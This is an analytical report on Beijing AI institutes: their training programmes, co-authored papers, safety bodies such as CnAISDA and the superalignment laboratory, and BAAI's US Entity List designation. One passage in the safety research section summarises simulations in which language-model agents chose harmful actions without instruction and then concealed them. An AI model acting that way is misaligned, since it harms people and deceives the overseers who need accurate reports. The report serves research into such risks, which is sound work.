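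BIGAI has two programmes of its own, both named after the character 通 ("general") in its Chinese name.

| | Zhongguancun Academy | Tong Class (通班) | BIGAI's doctoral programme (通计划) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 2024 | 2021 | 2023 |
| Level | Doctorate | Bachelor's degree | Doctorate |
| Home universities | 31 partners | Peking University and Tsinghua | Leading universities across China, including Shanghai Jiao Tong |
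| Role of the institute | Courses, projects and a second supervisor | Research internships and a training base | Projects and a second supervisor |
| Choice of topic | An existing project or one that students propose | Varies with the course and internship | A BIGAI project or a proposal that fits BIGAI's plans |

Peking University's Tong Class leads to a degree in artificial intelligence and mixes the sciences with the humanities. Tsinghua's belongs to the Department of Automation, leads to an engineering degree and builds on control, information and systems theory. Both classes give BIGAI early contact with strong students, whom it hopes to keep as researchers. Several first-year members later interned there.

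In BIGAI's doctoral programme, which has the education ministry's support, each university sets aside places and matches them to projects and supervisors. Students at the Zhongguancun Academy join a project on their first day, while those in BIGAI's programme seem to start working with the institute later. One student at Shanghai Jiao Tong, three months into the doctorate, expected to work closely with BIGAI after finishing the required courses. Another, at the University of Science and Technology of China, began as a remote intern. Both accounts come from a recruitment brochure and may not be typical, but they fit a programme that draws on universities far from Beijing.

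Tsinghua supplies students to both BIGAI and the Zhongguancun Academy, but this connects the two institutes only if the students or their supervisors go on to work together.

### Joint papers

LabIndex reports no documented joint papers or shared leaders between BAAI and the two Zhongguancun bodies. The names and posts above are consistent with the claim about leaders, but the claim about papers needs separate evidence, especially since LabIndex has made mistakes about who still works where.

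*RLinf* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents software for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. The model produces answers or actions, another program often scores them, and the model adjusts. These steps need different amounts of memory and computing power. If they take turns on the same chips, a few long answers can delay everything else. In a test on 64 chips, many sat idle while fewer than 5% of the answers remained unfinished. If each step has its own chips, the later steps have to wait for the first results.

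A developer describes the steps once, and RLinf then measures how each one behaves and determines which should share chips and which should run side by side. In the team's tests, training ran 1.1 to 2.13 times as fast as on earlier systems, with the largest gain in embodied AI.

The paper has 27 authors. Five list the Zhongguancun Academy as an affiliation, and none lists BAAI or BIGAI. Of those five, the first author, Chao Yu, also lists Tsinghua, another also lists Peking University, and the other three list only the academy. Eleven authors are from the company Infinigence AI, and the corresponding author is at Tsinghua. This looks like a collaboration between the academy, universities and a company, rather than a single professor adding a second affiliation.

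RLinf is consistent with LabIndex's claim that there are no joint papers, but one paper can't establish that. He Zhang's move from BAAI to the Zhongguancun Academy makes a joint paper plausible. If he finished a project at the academy that he had begun at BAAI, the paper could list both institutions even if their teams had never worked together.

The PhysBrain papers of 2025 and 2026 instead connect the two Zhongguancun bodies with each other and with Chen Kai's company, DeepCybo. DeepCybo's tests of BAAI's RoboBrain don't count as joint work, because anyone can download the model.

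Author lists are a poor guide to BIGAI's involvement in a paper because its people may publish under a university's name. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 authors, none of whom gives BIGAI, BAAI or either Zhongguancun body as an affiliation. Three are from Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Zhu has headed, including Yang Yaodong, who also has a post at Beijing-AISI. Zhu's position is not enough to count this as a BIGAI paper, and not every Peking University paper is a link between BIGAI and BAAI.

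These two author lists, both from 2025, are too few to show how often any of the institutes publish jointly. BIGAI's shared laboratories with Peking University and Tsinghua are better evidence of how it works with others, because they have a common research programme and, in Peking University's case, a common director.

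## AI safety work and outside assessments

Most of Beijing's known AI safety work comes from its universities, CASIA, BAAI and a specialised city institute, Beijing-AISI. AI safety here means preventing harm by AI systems, ranging from dangerous advice to a loss of human control. The main safety organisations' membership lists do not include BIGAI or the two Zhongguancun bodies. Researchers at these institutes may still work on safety, because the lists only show which institutions joined.

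### The founders of CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network that represents China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes. It launched in February 2025 alongside an international AI summit in Paris. Six of its eight founders are in Beijing: Tsinghua University, Peking University, BAAI, CASIA and two bodies under the industry ministry, the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The other two are the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

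DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) took these names from the association's website a few days before the launch. The same eight appear in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a Tsinghua news item from July 2026. BIGAI and the two Zhongguancun bodies are on neither list. The later list also covers only founders, so other institutions may have joined since.

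CnAISDA is mainly a diplomatic body. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found few signs that it tests AI models itself, as the British and American institutes do. Some of its members, including BAAI, CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory, run their own tests. These tests range from checking for answers that could harm China's image to checking whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues say the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

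Tsinghua is the centre of the network, and CnAISDA uses a Tsinghua address and phone number. In July 2026 the association held a closed meeting in Shanghai for more than 70 people, and three of the four co-hosts were Tsinghua institutes. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, presented his team's work on automated safety tests and named three main risks: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's own thinking.

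BAAI's most distinctive contribution is bringing people together. At its conference in June 2024, several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea of a Chinese safety institute after comments by Max Tegmark, a US-based AI researcher. According to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, senior BAAI figures such as Huang Tiejun have also been closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists issue joint warnings. In AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), Singer and colleagues later called BAAI a key convener for AI development in Beijing.

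### The city's own safety institutions

Beijing-AISI launched in September 2024. According to Liu Chao Lab, a research group at Beijing Normal University, it is a new-type research institution under the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology. This gives it a different overseer from BAAI, which the municipal science commission helped to launch. Beijing-AISI says it monitors risks, evaluates models and develops safeguards, and that it is building safer foundation models, the large general models on which developers base other systems. Singer and colleagues say only that it "appears to" carry out safety-relevant evaluations of Chinese models.

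Beijing-AISI's director, Zeng Yi, is also a professor at CASIA. In June 2024 he announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network", and that September he showed a slide at the United Nations with almost the same name that CnAISDA now uses in Chinese. Singer and colleagues write that several groups once seemed to be competing to become China's national safety institute, and that Zeng helped build CnAISDA. Yet CASIA became a founder of CnAISDA, while Beijing-AISI, which is devoted entirely to safety, did not. BIGAI's absence from the list of founders is therefore weak evidence about whether it does any safety research.

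CASIA leads the Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Superalignment, a separate organisation with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as co-founders. Superalignment means keeping AI systems that are more capable than people in line with human intentions. The laboratory has more than 50 researchers in fields including AI, psychology, brain science and ethics, according to Liu Chao Lab's *Laboratory Profile*. They aim to combine outside supervision of a model with changes to its internal workings. The laboratory's deputy director, Liu Chao, is a professor of psychology.

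On 29 March 2025 the city announced a wider network, the Beijing Collaborative Innovation Matrix for AI Safety and Governance. It includes the superalignment laboratory and six other Beijing key laboratories. Liu Chao Lab names only one of the six, the Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Standards, so most of the membership is unknown. BIGAI and Tsinghua have a Beijing key laboratory for embodied AI, but there is no evidence that it belongs to the network. The city made the announcement at the Zhongguancun Forum, an annual technology conference, but the venue is not evidence that the Zhongguancun Academy is involved.

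| Institution | CnAISDA founder | Named research partner of Beijing-AISI | Role in the superalignment laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA | Yes | Yes, through its parent body | Leader |
| Peking University | Yes | Yes | Co-founder |
| Tsinghua University | Yes | Yes | None named |
| Beijing Normal University | No | Yes | Co-founder |
| CAICT | Yes | Yes | None named |
| BAAI | Yes | No | None named |
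| BIGAI | No | No | None named |
| Two Zhongguancun bodies | No | No | None named |

Beijing-AISI's partner list is open-ended because it includes "other relevant research institutions". BAAI and Beijing-AISI have some contact. A safety report from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international organisation, lists Zeng and BAAI's Bu Yuyan among its contributors and programme members. But the report also lists people who only commented on the text, so this is weak evidence of joint research.

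The Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center also opened in the western district of Mentougou on 1 March 2026. It will test data and AI systems, assess risks and help write standards, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026). The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", as DigiChina points out. A centre with this name may therefore focus more on data protection than on whether people can control advanced AI.

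### Safety research and the people behind it

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based safety organisation, describes two papers from early 2025 that illustrate research in the city. For one of them, researchers including Xu Wei of Tsinghua, with contributors from the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, ran 14,400 simulations in which 12 language models acted as agents in high-stakes situations such as wars and pandemics. Many models chose harmful actions without any malicious instruction and then tried to hide what they had done. Models with better reasoning often posed a higher risk.

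The other paper, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu, addressed how people could supervise an AI system whose work they can't judge directly. A person might instead assess a critique of the work, or a critique of that critique. In the team's experiments, people often found this easier and more accurate than judging the original answer. But current AI models struggled to critique their own work in this way, so the method can't yet run without people.

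Concordia AI highlighted seven technical papers that quarter and credited none of them to BAAI, BIGAI or the two Zhongguancun bodies. The selection was small and covered all of China, so this is at most a hint about where the most visible work took place.

Institutional lists also leave out some ties between people. Yang Yaodong works at Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, has led work on language-model safety at BAAI, and has a post at Beijing-AISI. Someone in his position can carry methods and contacts between institutions that have no formal agreement. Adding up the safety researchers at Peking University, BAAI and Beijing-AISI could also count him three times, which makes each institution's contribution harder to measure.

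BIGAI's closest work to AI safety is its attempt to build values into agents and assess those values with its Tong test. This work is relevant to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. But a good result on such a test doesn't show that an agent would accept correction or behave the same way if it had more power. These questions matter especially for BIGAI because its agents form their own goals.

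The best-known projects at the two Zhongguancun bodies focus on robots, medicine and faster training. RLinf, the training software that Zhongguancun Academy researchers helped write, could support safety research too, since developers also use reinforcement learning to make models refuse harmful requests. But the team's speed measurements don't show whether models trained with RLinf are safe. Safety work at the Zhongguancun Academy could be hard to spot from outside because its students belong to partner universities and might publish safety papers under those universities' names.

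Readers may also confuse the Academy with Zhongguancun Laboratory, a separate national body with a similar name. Concordia AI reports that experts at the laboratory described catastrophic AI risks as "unknown unknowns" and quoted warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

### How outside analysts see the institutes

Foreign analysts have mainly treated BIGAI as a competitor. CSET reports that several of BIGAI's leading scientists trained under US government programmes. It also says Zhu told senior state bodies that his project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", China's programme to build nuclear weapons and launch a satellite. His comparison is not evidence that the government gave BIGAI the same priority. CSET takes the project seriously because of Zhu's earlier work, his professional network and his openness to other methods. It urges American officials to follow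 Chinese AI more closely, mainly through public sources.

Singer and colleagues instead ask what CnAISDA reveals about Chinese policy. They conclude that some of its leading experts are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government probably supports it mainly to take part in international discussions. They see economic growth as the government's more immediate priority. They also think the network's form is useful to the state because it brings several institutions together without choosing a winner. That could help explain why Beijing has so many safety bodies with overlapping members.

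Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media and Party documents, so their account depends less on the institutions' own publicity than most descriptions do. It still relies partly on insiders, especially for how close CnAISDA is to the government. The association's leaders said they had official support, which Singer and colleagues find credible, though the exact relationship remains unclear. Concordia AI raised the same question soon after the launch and noted that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed the association. It also asked what CnAISDA would do inside China and whether it could test models. Concordia AI organises safety discussions in China, so it knows the field first-hand but is also a participant in it.

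These studies don't compare the two Zhongguancun bodies with BAAI or BIGAI. CSET's study is about BIGAI, and the Carnegie paper is about CnAISDA. The anonymous directory LabIndex comes closer to a direct comparison, but it rarely cites sources for its claims.

### BAAI and the US Entity List

The US government has judged BAAI much more harshly. On 25 March 2025 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a register of organisations it considers a risk to American security or foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accuses BAAI and the company Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology of seeking American goods to support China's military modernisation. It says the two developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". The notice gives no supporting evidence and doesn't say which of them did what.

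Suppliers now need a licence to send BAAI any item covered by American export rules, and officials review applications with a presumption of refusal. The restriction also applies to some foreign-made products, so a supplier can't always avoid it by shipping from another country. This gives BAAI a strong reason to use Chinese chips and develop its FlagOS software. The committee in charge of the list of restricted organisations can add one by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

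Chen reports in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation* that BAAI called its listing a mistake and demanded its reversal. BAAI described itself as a "non-governmental, non-profit research institution" that shares its results with the world, and said it had released about 200 open models. The city helped to found BAAI and pays for some of its work, though "non-governmental" may be accurate as a legal description. Open publication doesn't rebut the military accusation, since an army can also use an open model.

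The listing could also affect safety work. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025) reports that BAAI responded by pointing to its part in international safety dialogues. The Wire China (2025) argued that the blacklisting would make it harder for countries to cooperate on AI's risks. The rules restrict exports, so scientists can still meet BAAI's staff and discuss published research. Joint testing is harder if it involves controlled chips, software or unpublished technical details, and cautious institutions may avoid BAAI even when the law allows contact.

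In July 2026, the US Entity List in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, had no entry for BIGAI, Beijing-AISI, Beijing Normal University or the Zhongguancun Academy under their usual English names. This doesn't settle whether the Zhongguancun Institute is listed, because its name would appear elsewhere in the alphabetical list. Washington added nobody to the list between October 2025 and late June 2026, according to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026).

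The restrictions may still affect the Zhongguancun Academy through its partners. Beihang University and Beijing Institute of Technology are both on the list, and students from both helped start the academy's breast surgery project. An American supplier selling equipment for such a project would need to check whether either university was a party to the sale.
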